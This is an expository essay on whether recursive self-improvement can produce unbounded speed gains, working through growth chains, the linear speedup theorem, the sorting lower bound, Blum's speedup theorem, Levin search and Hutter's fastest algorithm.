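# Whether recursive self-improvement can yield unbounded speed gains

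## What "unbounded speed gains" could mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at making further improvements. The system may be a program that rewrites its own code, or an AI system that designs a separate successor. Either way, the result is a chain of programs or systems in which each one produces the next. Whether a chain can keep getting faster or more capable without limit is partly a question for the theory of computation, where mathematicians have proved several exact results. It is also a question about real compilers, algorithms and AI systems, whose gains people can measure.

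*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the best-known argument that a chain of self-improvement would take off. Good, a statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

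Good's argument implies that every machine has a successor, but not how much better each successor is or how long it takes to build. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, says the argument's most crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" without assuming anything so strong. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, applies the term even to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

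### Counting steps

Computer scientists usually measure a program's speed by its running time, the number of elementary steps, such as adding two numbers or comparing two names, that it takes on a given input. Counting steps instead of seconds shows whether the program itself has improved, because a better program takes fewer steps, while a faster chip only shortens each one.

A program's running time depends on the size of its input, n. Suppose one program needs 100n steps and another needs n². At n = 10, the second program is faster, taking 100 steps while the first takes 1,000. At n = 100, they take the same number of steps. At n = 1,000,000, the first takes 100 million steps and the second takes a trillion, so the first is 10,000 times faster, and this ratio keeps growing with n.

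The 100 in "100n" is a constant factor, meaning that it multiplies the running time by the same amount whatever the input size. Asymptotic comparisons ignore constant factors and consider only how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. This simplification is often appropriate, but Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, warns that hidden constants can make the asymptotically slower program faster in practice, as they do here for every input smaller than 100.

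### Four claims and three chains

Someone who predicts "unbounded speed gains" could mean any of these:

- The chain never ends. Every program in it has a faster successor.
- The total speedup passes every number. The chain eventually runs a thousand times faster than its first program, then a million times faster, and so on.
- The speedup grows with the size of the input, so that no constant factor captures it.
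- The chain reaches infinite speed in finite time, passing every finite speed before some fixed date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish these meanings. In each chain below, the first program has speed 1, and the unit of time could be a year.

| Chain | Speed after 10 rounds | Time used | If the rounds continue forever |
|---|---|---|---|
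| Round k multiplies speed by 1 + 1/2^k, one round per unit | 2.38 | 10 | Speed never passes 2.385 |
| Each round doubles speed, one round per unit | 1,024 | 10 | Speed passes every number but is finite at every date |
| Each round doubles speed and takes half as long as the last, starting at one unit | 1,024 | 1.998 | Speed is infinite at time 2 |

The gains in the top row are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. The chain has no last program, but the product of all the factors converges to 2.384231 (On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, A079555). Chalmers describes a similar way the proportionality thesis could fail, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, this infinite series of improvements leaves the system about 21% above its starting point.

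Shrinking gains can also produce unbounded speed. If round k multiplies speed by 1 + 1/k, the gains are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, approaching zero. The factors are 2/1, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, and when they are multiplied, everything cancels except the last numerator. After n rounds the speed is therefore n + 1 times its starting value, which grows without limit. In general, the total speedup stays finite exactly when the gains, written as fractions, have a finite sum. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 1, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Whether the speedup is bounded therefore depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. The fact that each is smaller than the last is not enough to show a limit, though people often offer it as proof.

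Doubling at fixed intervals is ordinary exponential growth. No chain of software improvements can sustain it on a single input, because running time is a whole number of steps. A program that takes a million steps can double in speed at most 19 times, since a 20th doubling would require it to finish in less than one step. Unlimited total speedup therefore requires either larger and larger inputs, which leave more steps to eliminate, or hardware that keeps reducing the time each step takes.

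The chain with shrinking rounds has the same gains as steady doubling, but each round takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. Chalmers gives a version of this chain, crediting Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996). Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work by AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year and the two after that in six months, and infinitely many generations pass within four years.

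Chalmers adds that known physics rules out continuing this indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise treats a singularity as a feature of certain growth equations, which must stop matching reality before the date of the singularity. Growth can also outpace every exponential without having a singularity.

A single improvement can produce a speedup that grows with the size of the input. Replacing the n² program above with the 100n program gives a speedup of n/100, which grows without limit as n increases. An endless chain of improvements can also give an unlimited total speedup when each improvement gains only a constant factor. Theorists have known for decades how to build such a chain, but it is useless in practice.

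### Speed from a bigger alphabet

The construction concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has one or more tapes divided into cells, a head on each tape that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determine each step. Under the linear speedup theorem, if a machine with at least two tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any number c, however large, another machine with the same number of tapes solves it in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps.

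The trick is to pack several symbols into one. Suppose the old tape holds a, b, b, a, b, a. The new machine has a larger alphabet, with a separate symbol for each possible triple, so it can store the same text in two cells: (a,b,b) and (a,b,a). It begins by rewriting its input in this form, which accounts for the 2n + 3 steps. After that, with m old symbols in each cell, it works in bursts:

1. It spends four moves looking at the current cell and the cells on either side, and holds their contents in its internal state.
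2. The old machine's head could not leave those three cells within m steps, so the new machine's rule table can contain the result of all m steps in advance.
3. It writes that result, which takes at most two more moves.

Six new steps thus replace m old ones, so setting m = 6c makes the main part of the computation run c times faster. Setting c to 2, 4, 8 and so on gives an endless chain of speedups. If a problem's running time grows faster than n, the chain's total speedup exceeds any given number on large enough inputs.

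The faster machine has to be much larger. To run ten times faster, it must pack 60 symbols into one. If the old alphabet had two symbols, the new one needs 2^60, about a billion billion, and the rule table has to cover them all. In the theory, each move counts as one step whatever the size of the alphabet, but a real computer needs circuits to tell the symbols apart. The nearest thing in engineering is a wider processor, which handles 64 bits in one instruction where an older chip handled eight. That is a real gain, but it requires more circuitry, and a program running on a given chip cannot obtain it by rewriting itself.

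The theorem also does not carry over to models that resemble ordinary computers more closely. On a random-access machine, which can reach any memory cell in one step, theorists have proved that a constant factor of extra time makes more problems solvable. This could not be true if every program there had a version ten or a hundred times faster. Anyone claiming endless speedup therefore has to specify what counts as a step, and whether a step late in the chain does the same amount of physical work as an early one.

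### A floor under sorting

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove a limit on how much a chain of improvements can speed up a program. One example is sorting a list of 1,000 different items with a program that can learn their order only by comparing two items at a time. The items can be in any of 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 × ... × 1), and the program must tell all of these apart because each requires a different rearrangement.

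A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so some orders require a third comparison. For 1,000 items, 2^k must be at least 1,000!, so k must be at least log2(1000!), or about 8,529.4. Every program that sorts 1,000 items by comparing pairs must therefore make at least 8,530 comparisons on some lists. Computer scientists call this kind of result a lower bound, meaning a proof that no program of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps.

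Merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, is already close to the lower bound for any comparison sort. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller. On 1,000 items it needs at most 8,977 comparisons, 447 more than the lower bound. A chain of successively better comparison sorts that starts from merge sort can therefore reduce the worst-case count by only about 5%, no matter how long the chain is. In 1959, Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson achieved most of that reduction in one step with a method that needs at most 8,641 comparisons, which leaves at most 111 to save. On a million items, the possible reduction from merge sort is only about 2.4%.

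A chain that started from a worse algorithm would show a larger total speedup. Comparing every item with every other takes 499,500 comparisons, so a chain that began there and reached merge sort would have sped up 56-fold. Extrapolating from that speedup would badly overestimate the next improvement.

The bound applies only to methods "of a stated kind", here those that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, a program can count how often each number occurs and then write the numbers out in order, without comparing any two of them. Its running time grows in proportion to n, so on long enough lists it is faster than every comparison sort. A self-improving system that could change its method this way would avoid the minimum of 8,530 comparisons, though it would still have to read all 1,000 items. The bound also limits only the number of comparisons, and better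 hardware can make each one faster.

Sorting is one of many problems with a limit on how fast they can be solved. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Some problems, for example, are solvable in n^5000 steps but not in n^4999. No chain of programs can bring the growth of such a problem's running time below a certain rate.

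Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, so a lower bound on running time does not guarantee that one exists.

### Speed and capability

Everything so far concerns speed on a fixed task, where all the programs in a chain give correct answers and only the number of steps changes. Good had capability in mind, meaning which tasks a machine can do and how well it does them. Chalmers treats speed and capability as logically independent, so either could explode without the other. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) asks whether, if two programs respond identically to every input, the faster one is more intelligent.

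A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe cannot play any better, and running it a million times faster will not win it more games. Yampolskiy makes the same point with checkers, which researchers have solved. Chess also has an optimal strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but Hutter notes that nobody could carry out that search in practice. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

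In chess, though, speed and capability are hard to separate. A program with a fixed time to move can look further ahead if it runs faster, so it usually plays better. Hutter observes that many AI algorithms likewise produce better results with more computing power, but that in complicated situations, especially those involving learning, many of them level off short of the best possible result. How much a given speedup improves capability therefore depends on the task and the algorithm.

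Capability is also harder to measure than speed. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning once everyone agrees on what a step is, whereas a scale of intelligence is partly a matter of choice. Hutter imagines a chess program whose playing strength at time t equals t, on a scale where perfect play scores 1, so its strength rises steadily toward 1. If someone reports the same strength as 1/(1 − t), the score grows without bound as t approaches 1 and the graph shows a singularity, although the program plays the same games. Chalmers notes that, conversely, almost any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that it does not.

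Partly for this reason, recent growth models of AI research often track computational efficiency instead of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that runaway growth in such a model is an "efficiency explosion", and that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. Even "improvement" is ambiguous for general-purpose software, since, as Yampolskiy remarks, a new version may do better in one area and worse in another.

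Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, make a similar distinction in a review of 1,250 recent papers. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed external test and the process converges. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the machinery by which it improves. Nearly all the papers fall into the bounded category, where a lower bound or a perfect score can stop a chain's progress. Each limit applies only to its own task. A chain whose sorting program has reached the lower bound can't improve further at sorting, but the proof doesn't limit what else its later members might learn to do.

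## Blum's speedup theorem: problems with no fastest program

Successive improvements to a comparison sort soon bring it close to the minimum possible running time. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that, for any margin chosen in advance, there are problems for which every program can be replaced by one that is faster by that margin. His theorem is the strongest known mathematical guarantee of endless improvement, so its scope matters. Blum began the work as a graduate student who wanted to study the resources computation requires without tying the study to one kind of machine, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *Favorite Theorems* (2005).

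### Two axioms for cost

The linear speedup theorem depends on what counts as a step, and it fails on random-access machines. Blum avoided this difficulty by proving his theorem for every reasonable measure of cost at once. He numbered all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and required only two things of a measure:

1. The cost of program i on input x is a definite number exactly when program i halts on x.
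2. Given any i, x and m, a computer can determine whether the cost of program i on x equals m.

Running time satisfies both axioms. We can check whether a program takes exactly 500 steps by running it for 500 steps and seeing whether it halts on the last one. *Computational speed-up by effective operators* (Meyer and Fischer, 1972) points out that memory also satisfies them, provided that memory use is treated as undefined for a program that loops forever in a finite space.

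Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, give examples of measures that fail the axioms. A measure that assigns zero to every program breaks the first axiom, because it gives a value even to programs that never halt. Assigning zero only to programs that halt satisfies the first axiom but breaks the second, because anyone who could determine whether the value was zero could determine whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this for every program.

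The axioms are loose, but any two measures that satisfy them are related. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that some computable function of a program's resource use under one measure is an upper limit on its resource use under the other, for all but a finite number of inputs. The limit may be enormous, so it is useless for comparing real machines, but it means that a large enough speedup under one measure is also a speedup under any other.

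### The theorem

Let time_i(x) be the cost of program i on input x. Blum's theorem is that for every computable function r(x, y) there is a computable function f, whose only values are 0 and 1, such that every program i for f has a rival program j for f with

r(x, time_j(x)) ≤ time_i(x) for almost all inputs x.

The choice of r comes first, and r can grow arbitrarily fast as long as it is computable. The problem f depends on r but not on the program i, so the same f works for every i.

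Let r(x, y) = 2^y. For any program that computes f, there is another so much faster that 2 raised to the power of its running time is at most the running time of the original. If the original takes 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits, the faster program takes at most 1,000. The faster program can be improved in the same way, so the running time can fall from t to log₂ t, then to log₂ log₂ t, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft note that there is no limit to how often this can happen. The total speedup exceeds any given number on large enough inputs, and even a single step gives a larger speedup as inputs grow.

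Meyer and Fischer strengthened the result. In Blum's version, the margin at x depends only on x and the faster program's running time at x, while Meyer and Fischer let it also depend on that program's running times at other inputs, through any procedure called a total effective operator. One consequence is that for some functions, every program i has a faster program j with time_j(time_j(x)) ≤ time_i(x) on almost all inputs. For example, if j takes 2^x steps, then i takes at least 2^(2^x) on almost all inputs.

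Blum's speedup theorem is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems have a lower bound on how fast their running time grows. The speedup theorem is about other problems, and Blum also showed that some problems cannot be sped up much.

### How to build such a problem

Blum designed the artificial problem f so that fast programs get it wrong. Sheffield, in a blog post adapted from Dexter Kozen's textbook *Theory of Computation*, gives a short version of the proof in which, for every program that computes f, another computes it in about the square root of the time. The value of f depends only on the length n of the input, so all inputs of the same length have the same answer.

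On the input of length n, program i has a budget of 2^(2^(n−i)) steps. These are some of the budgets:

| Length | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 | Program 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 2 | | |
| 5 | 65,536 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 2 | |
| 6 | 4,294,967,296 | 65,536 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Each budget is the square root of the one to its left. To find f(n), go through the lengths s = 1, 2, ..., n in order and keep a list of programs to cross off:

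1. Run programs 1 to s on the input of length s, stopping each one when its budget runs out.
2. Among the programs that finished in time and are not yet on the list, cross off the one with the lowest number.
3. When s reaches n, let f(n) be the opposite of that program's answer. If no program qualified, let f(n) be 0.

Suppose that at length 4, only programs 2 and 4 finish in time, and program 2 answers 1. The procedure crosses off program 2 and sets f(4) to 0, so program 2 does not compute f. At length 5, the same two programs finish in time. Program 2 is already crossed off, so the procedure crosses off program 4 and makes f(5) the opposite of its answer. Diagonalization means defining a function this way, by making it differ from each program in turn.

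A program that finishes within its budget at some length can avoid being crossed off only if the procedure crosses off a lower-numbered program at that length instead. Program i has only i − 1 programs below it, so this can happen at most i − 1 times. Any program i that computes f must therefore take more than 2^(2^(n−i)) steps at every length n ≥ i, with at most i − 1 exceptions.

The procedure above computes f, but a faster program exists. At length 6, nearly all the procedure's work may be running program 1, for up to 4,294,967,296 steps. Program 1 can affect the value of f at only one length, the one where the procedure crosses it off. A faster program can have that fact built in, as an instruction such as "cross off program 1 at length 9, where it answers 0" or "never cross off program 1". It doesn't need to run program 1, so its longest simulation at length 6 takes at most 65,536 steps.

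A program that contains the corresponding facts about programs 1 to k runs in time at most proportional to 2^(2^(n−k)), including the overhead of simulation. Setting k to i + 1 gives about the square root of the time that program i needs. The faster program also has a number in the list of all programs, so the same argument gives a program faster than it, and so on.

To replace the square root with a logarithm, the budgets must grow faster. Hartmanis and Hopcroft use a function h with h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1, and give program i a budget of h(n − i). With r(y) = 2^y, the values of h are 1, 3, 9, 513 and a number with 155 digits. They count memory instead of time because a machine can reuse the same stretch of tape for successive simulations. They then extend the result to all other measures through the computable limits described above.

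van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, remarked that the theorem was easy to state but had no easy proof. Computers have since checked part of it. Asperti (2015), in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, used a proof assistant to verify a version in which the faster program may give wrong answers on finitely many inputs.

Sheffield's f also has a lower bound on its running time. However large i is, 2^(2^(n−i)) eventually overtakes 2^n, so every program for f takes more than 2^n steps on long inputs. The chain of programs improves forever, by more than any constant factor at each step, but every program in it is still far too slow to be useful. A proof that improvement never ends therefore doesn't show that a problem ever becomes practical to solve.

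### Why any one input gains only a few times

A program that takes 2^65536 steps on some input needs far more steps than any physical computer could carry out, since the number has 19,729 digits. Repeatedly replacing the running time with its base-2 logarithm gives 65,536, then 16, 4, 2 and 1. After these five speedups, the running time on that input is a single step, and no further speedup is possible.

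The larger each speedup is, the fewer are possible. A program that takes a million steps can double in speed 19 times, but it can be sped up only four times if each speedup must satisfy Blum's inequality with r = 2^y, because its successors can take at most 19, 4, 2 and 1 steps.

The chain can be endless because the inequality has to hold only on *almost all* inputs. Each new program has its own starting point, below which it may be as slow as the old one or slower. If one input lay beyond every starting point, the running time on that input would fall forever, which is impossible because running time is a whole number of steps. The starting points must therefore increase without limit.

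In the table of budgets, this happens one program at a time. At length 6, the procedure runs only six programs. Once a successor contains the facts about all six, it can look up f(6) without running any of them. Later programs in the chain save work only on longer inputs.

For any finite set of inputs, some program stores all the answers and looks them up. That program is about as fast as possible, though someone must first compute the answers with a slower one. Hartmanis and Hopcroft acknowledge that programmers usually care about a particular input or a finite range of inputs, which the theorem does not address. Van Emde Boas mentions the bluntest form of this objection, that a program which becomes faster only for inputs beyond 10^1000 is worthless for practical computing.

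Ignoring this restriction leads to absurd conclusions. Hartmanis and Hopcroft imagine two computers, one performing an astronomical number of operations per second and the other one operation every hundred years. If r is large enough to outweigh this difference, Blum's theorem provides an f such that, for every program for f on the fast computer, some program for f on the slow computer finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs. This is no practical reason to prefer the slow computer, because those inputs may be far too large for either machine, and there is no general way to find the program that the slow one needs.

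### Finding the next program

That last difficulty is the more serious one for a program meant to improve itself. The faster program for f has to contain a fact such as "never cross off program 1". If the procedure crosses off program 1 at length 9, running it up to length 9 will reveal this. If it never crosses off program 1, running it can't confirm that, because the crossing off could always come at the next length. Sheffield notes that checking whether such a table of facts is correct is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can do it in every case. The proof requires only that a correct table exist for every k, and one does.

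van Emde Boas reports that newcomers often miss this and come away thinking the proof contains a method for producing faster programs. One might still hope that a different construction would supply one. Blum ruled that out for large speedups, in two stages.

Blum's 1967 paper considered whether a computer could generate an endless list of correct programs for f such that every program for f has a much faster rival on the list. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show why this is impossible, again measuring memory rather than time. If such a list existed, a combined program could mark off two cells of tape, generate as much of the list as fits in half of that space, and run each listed program on the input in turn, stopping any that needs more space than is marked off. If none finished, it would mark off two more cells and try again. On almost all inputs, the combined program would need at most a constant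 factor more memory than any given program on the list. But it would also be a correct program for f, so some program on the list would have to use much less memory than it does, which contradicts that bound.

The same argument applies to a self-improving program that generates its successors mechanically, if they are all correct. The combined program does about as well, on large inputs, as every program in the endless chain, and someone could write it before the first round of improvement. If f has a large enough speedup, some program outside the chain is much faster than even the combined program.

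Blum at first took this result to mean that no effective procedure for speedup exists, where an effective procedure is a method that a computer can carry out and that always finishes. He later acknowledged that this was a mistake. An improving procedure might still work on the combined program itself and produce a program that was not on the original list. *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (Blum, 1971) closed this gap. As van Emde Boas states the theorem, once r is large enough, there is no total function f for which a computable procedure turns every program for f into an r-faster program for f.

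The impossibility result applies only to large enough speedups. For constant-factor speedups, the linear speedup theorem provides a mechanical method, since anyone can write out the rule table for the bigger alphabet. The impossibility result also excludes only a method that always works, so a procedure might still succeed on some programs for f and fail on others. A chain of improvements would need a method that always works if it were to continue indefinitely from any starting point.

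### Weaker speedups that a computer can find

Relaxing the requirements, for example by tolerating mistakes, makes mechanical improvement possible again. A faster program for f could leave out the first k programs without containing any facts about them. In van Emde Boas's version of the construction, the procedure crosses off every qualifying program at once, so each omitted program can cause an error on at most one input. The resulting program is much faster and is wrong on at most k inputs. Blum proved that if all the programs for a function have speedups of this kind, and the speedup is large enough, an effective procedure can produce them. In general, though, nobody can tell when the last mistake has occurred.

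The other way is to ask for a speedup on infinitely many inputs instead of almost all of them. Van Emde Boas gives an example, which he heard from Hartmanis, where the improvement takes no ingenuity. Each input consists of the text of a program, a separator and some filler. The correct answer is "yes" if that program, run on the whole input, exceeds a certain memory budget or answers "no". Otherwise it is "no".

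Suppose P is a correct program for this problem and its input begins with P's own text. If P answered "yes" or "no" within the budget, the correct answer would be the opposite. Since P is never wrong, it must exceed the budget on every such input, and the correct answer must be "yes".

This makes P easy to patch. The new program checks whether the input begins with P's text, answers "yes" immediately if it does, and otherwise runs P. It is vastly faster than P on infinitely many inputs and hardly any slower on the rest. But the patched program also exceeds the time limit on inputs that begin with its own text, so it needs another patch, and so on forever.

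This construction gives an endless chain of correct self-improvements that a computer can carry out. However, each patch improves performance only on inputs that refer to the previous version of the program.

Some less contrived tasks also have speedups on infinitely many inputs. One is confirming theorems of arithmetic with a program that halts on provable statements and runs forever on the rest. Blum and Ivan Marques characterized the tasks for which an effective procedure can turn any program into one that is much faster on infinitely many inputs. Van Emde Boas points out that most well-behaved undecidable theories qualify, including arithmetic. He doubts that this affects mathematical practice. There is no computable limit on the length of the original proofs, so even the shortened ones may be far too long to use.

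### Size against starting point

If a faster program for f exists but no effective procedure can find it, a limit on the program's size would still let a computer list all the candidates. Van Emde Boas shows that such a limit exists for functions like Sheffield's f.

The new program can store a single number v instead of a full table of facts about the first u programs. This number is how many of them the procedure will eventually cross off, so it has only u + 1 possible values, from 0 to u. The new program runs the slow simulations until it has crossed off v of the first u programs, and then stops running them. If v is too small, the program stops simulating too soon and gives some wrong answers. If v is too large, it never stops simulating and stays slow. Exactly one value makes the program both correct and fast, and no general method can identify it. A random guess would be right one time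 in u + 1, but there would be no sure way to tell whether it was.

A program that stores the full table is fast on practically all inputs, but the table must extend to the last length at which the procedure crosses off one of the first u programs. A program that stores only the number v stays small but is slow on inputs up to that same length. No one can compute this length in advance, so the size of the first program and the point where the second becomes fast are both unknown.

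Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. In van Emde Boas's version of the result, if a function has a sufficiently large speedup, no computable function of the original program can bound both the size of a faster program and the number of inputs on which it falls short of the promised gain.

Helm and Young (1971), in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, answered a question of Blum's by constructing functions for which any much more efficient program must also be larger, and the necessary increase in size grows faster than every computable function. A chain of successively faster programs for such a function would soon run into storage problems. Doubling the program's length at each step would not be enough, nor would any other growth schedule computable from the current program.

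### Which tasks have no fastest program

A self-improving program would ordinarily work on a task that people wanted done rather than on Blum's f, and that task might have a fastest program or something close to it. Even then, finding that program can be impossible to automate. Zeugmann (1988), sharpening an earlier theorem of Alton's, considered a class of very simple functions, each equal to 0 on all but finitely many inputs. Each has a program that is optimal up to a fixed computable margin, but no algorithm can convert every program for these functions into a nearly optimal program for the same function. Zeugmann also showed that, under a natural complexity measure, such an optimizer does exist for some other infinite classes of functions, so whether the search can be automated depends on the class.

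Endless speedup also occurs in problems that can be solved quickly, unlike Sheffield's f, which takes impossibly long to compute. Schnorr and G. Stumpf showed that on Turing machines, some programs whose running time is only slightly more than the logarithm of x (roughly the number of digits in x) can be replaced by programs that are faster by more than any constant factor. In one technical sense, drawn from topology, almost all computable yes-or-no problems have Blum speedup.

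Neither result identifies a problem that anyone already wanted to solve. The known examples come from diagonalization, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) reports a widespread belief that no "natural problem" has this kind of speedup. The belief is unproven, since ruling out such a speedup for a given task requires a proof about that task.

For a program trying to improve itself, the missing tables of facts are perhaps a more immediate concern than whether its task is natural. A better version may exist and even be short enough to write down, but the program cannot compute anything that would distinguish it from incorrect versions. Sheffield points out that the endless chain of faster programs depends on such versions, and that it disappears if a search considers only programs that come with a proof of their correctness and speed.

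## Universal search: one program within a constant factor of the best

Unlike Blum's artificial problems, an ordinary task may well have a fastest program that nobody has found. For many such tasks, theorists can still write a short program that runs within a constant factor of the fastest one's time. The short program searches through all possible programs while it works on the input, a method called universal search. A self-improving program that started from there could gain only a constant factor, but the constants are enormous, so the gain could still be very large.

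### Running every program at once

In 1973, Leonid Levin published the first universal search method for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be very hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication.

The search runs every possible program on the input in parallel, as Hutter explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^-l of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The search checks each output and stops at the first correct one. Most programs print nonsense or run forever, but each uses only its own share of the time.

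For this to work, the shares must add up to no more than 1. There are 2^l strings of l bits, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of any single length would use up all the time. The usual solution is a code in which no program is the beginning of another, as with complete phone numbers. The shares then add up to at most 1.

If a program of l bits needs t seconds to find an answer and have it checked, Levin search finishes within 2^l × t seconds, because it runs that program for one second in every 2^l. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the input. Levin search is therefore at most a constant factor slower than any program for the problem, including those that nobody has discovered.

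The constant grows quickly with the length of the program:

| Length of a program that needs one second | Time limit for Levin search |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 50 bits | 36 million years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 seconds, or 4 × 10^22 years |

The last figure is about three trillion times the age of the universe. Yet 100 bits is very short for a program, only slightly more than the 96 bits needed to store the word "intelligence" in ordinary text encoding.

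A better schedule cannot remove the constant factor, and it can speed up the search by at most a constant factor. Hutter compares a crude version of the search, SIMPLE, with a more refined one, SEARCH. SIMPLE gives every second step to the first program on its list, every second remaining step to the second program, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Since SEARCH is a program on that list, it gets a fixed fraction of the steps, so SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor.

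The same reasoning covers self-improving programs. A program that rewrites itself many times before it answers still starts as a fixed text, and Levin search runs that text along with all the others. If the text has l bits, the program, including all its rewrites, can be at most 2^l times faster than Levin search. For a starting program of one megabyte, or eight million bits, this factor has about 2.4 million digits.

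Levin search is efficient only when checking is fast. Hutter says it seems unsuitable for matrix multiplication, because the obvious way to check a product is to multiply the matrices again. Sheffield avoids this by checking whether A × B = C with a random test, which picks a random column v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. For n × n matrices, each side takes about n² steps to compute, and a wrong C fails the test at least half the time, so a few repetitions catch nearly every error. With this test, Levin search is an asymptotically optimal randomized program for matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication therefore cannot have the endless large speedups of Blum's f, at least among programs that may use random numbers.

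### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm, which he calls M, needs no quick way to check answers and has no factor of 2^l in front of the running time. It starts from any correct program for the problem, or from an exact mathematical definition of the answer. It then divides its time among three tasks that run in parallel:

- Task A gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system of mathematics. When a proof shows that some program p always gives the right answer and never takes more than t(x) steps on input x, task A adds p and t to a list.
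- Task B gets another 10%. For each program on the list, it calculates the time limit t(x) for the actual input, and it keeps track of which program has the lowest limit so far.
- Task C gets the remaining 80% and runs that program. It allows one step, then starts again and allows two, then four, then eight, changing to a better program at a restart if task B has found one. When a run finishes, M prints the answer and stops.

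Levin search divides its time among all programs, whereas M spends four-fifths of its time on one. M also divides time in Levin's way within task B, but calculating a program's time limit is usually much quicker than running the program. For example, the standard method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at most 2n³ steps, and calculating 2n³ takes hardly any time even when n is large.

Hutter proves that for every program p with a suitable proof,

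time of M on x ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the restarts. In the worst case, one run stops just short of the t steps that p needs, and the next run allows almost twice as many. All the runs together then add up to at most 4t steps. Task C has only 80% of the time, so M needs up to 4t/0.8 = 5t. Hutter could reduce the factor to just above 4 by giving task C a larger share, but not further.

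M does not contradict Blum's speedup theorem, because M uses only programs that have proofs. If every program for Blum's f had a proof of its correctness and of an accurate, easily calculated time limit, M would be a program for f that no other could beat by much more than a factor of five on large inputs, which Blum's theorem rules out. Some fast programs for f must therefore lack such proofs, so task A never adds them to its list.

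The formal system M uses also cannot prove M correct, a point Hutter credits to Peter van Emde Boas. Such a proof would show that the system is free of contradictions, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. Mathematicians can prove M correct only by reasoning outside the system. A self-improving program that accepted only successors proved correct in that system would reject M.

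Hutter's second theorem shows that if M starts from the shortest program that provably solves the problem, the resulting program is only a fixed number of instructions longer and has the same speed guarantee. By contrast, programs for Helm and Young's functions must become much longer as they become faster. Where proofs are available, longer programs can save time, but their running time cannot grow more slowly than M's by more than a constant factor.

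### What the constants hide

If every program in a chain of self-improving programs has a proof and an easily calculated time limit, none of them can be guaranteed to run more than five times faster than M on large inputs, even if the chain is endless. Sheffield notes that if a sequence of programs has provable time limits that approach some rate of growth, a single program achieves that rate.

The constant c is so large that this means little in practice. Hutter's formula for c is 40 × 2^(L+1), multiplied by a quantity that grows with L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which would fit into 125 characters of text, c would be about 8.6 × 10^302 steps even without the L² part.

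Suppose the known program for a problem takes n² steps, and an undiscovered one takes 100n steps and has a 1,000-bit proof. M's guarantee improves on n² only when n is above about 3 × 10^151, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. On any input that could physically exist, task C would almost certainly finish running the known program long before task A reached the proof, though this could take up to five times as long as running the known program alone.

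A researcher who discovered the 100n program would get an immediate 10,000-fold speedup on a million items, but asymptotically the program is at most five times faster than M. Nearly all the usable speedup lies in terms that the asymptotic comparison ignores, so the theorem does not show that a chain of practical programs would soon stop improving.

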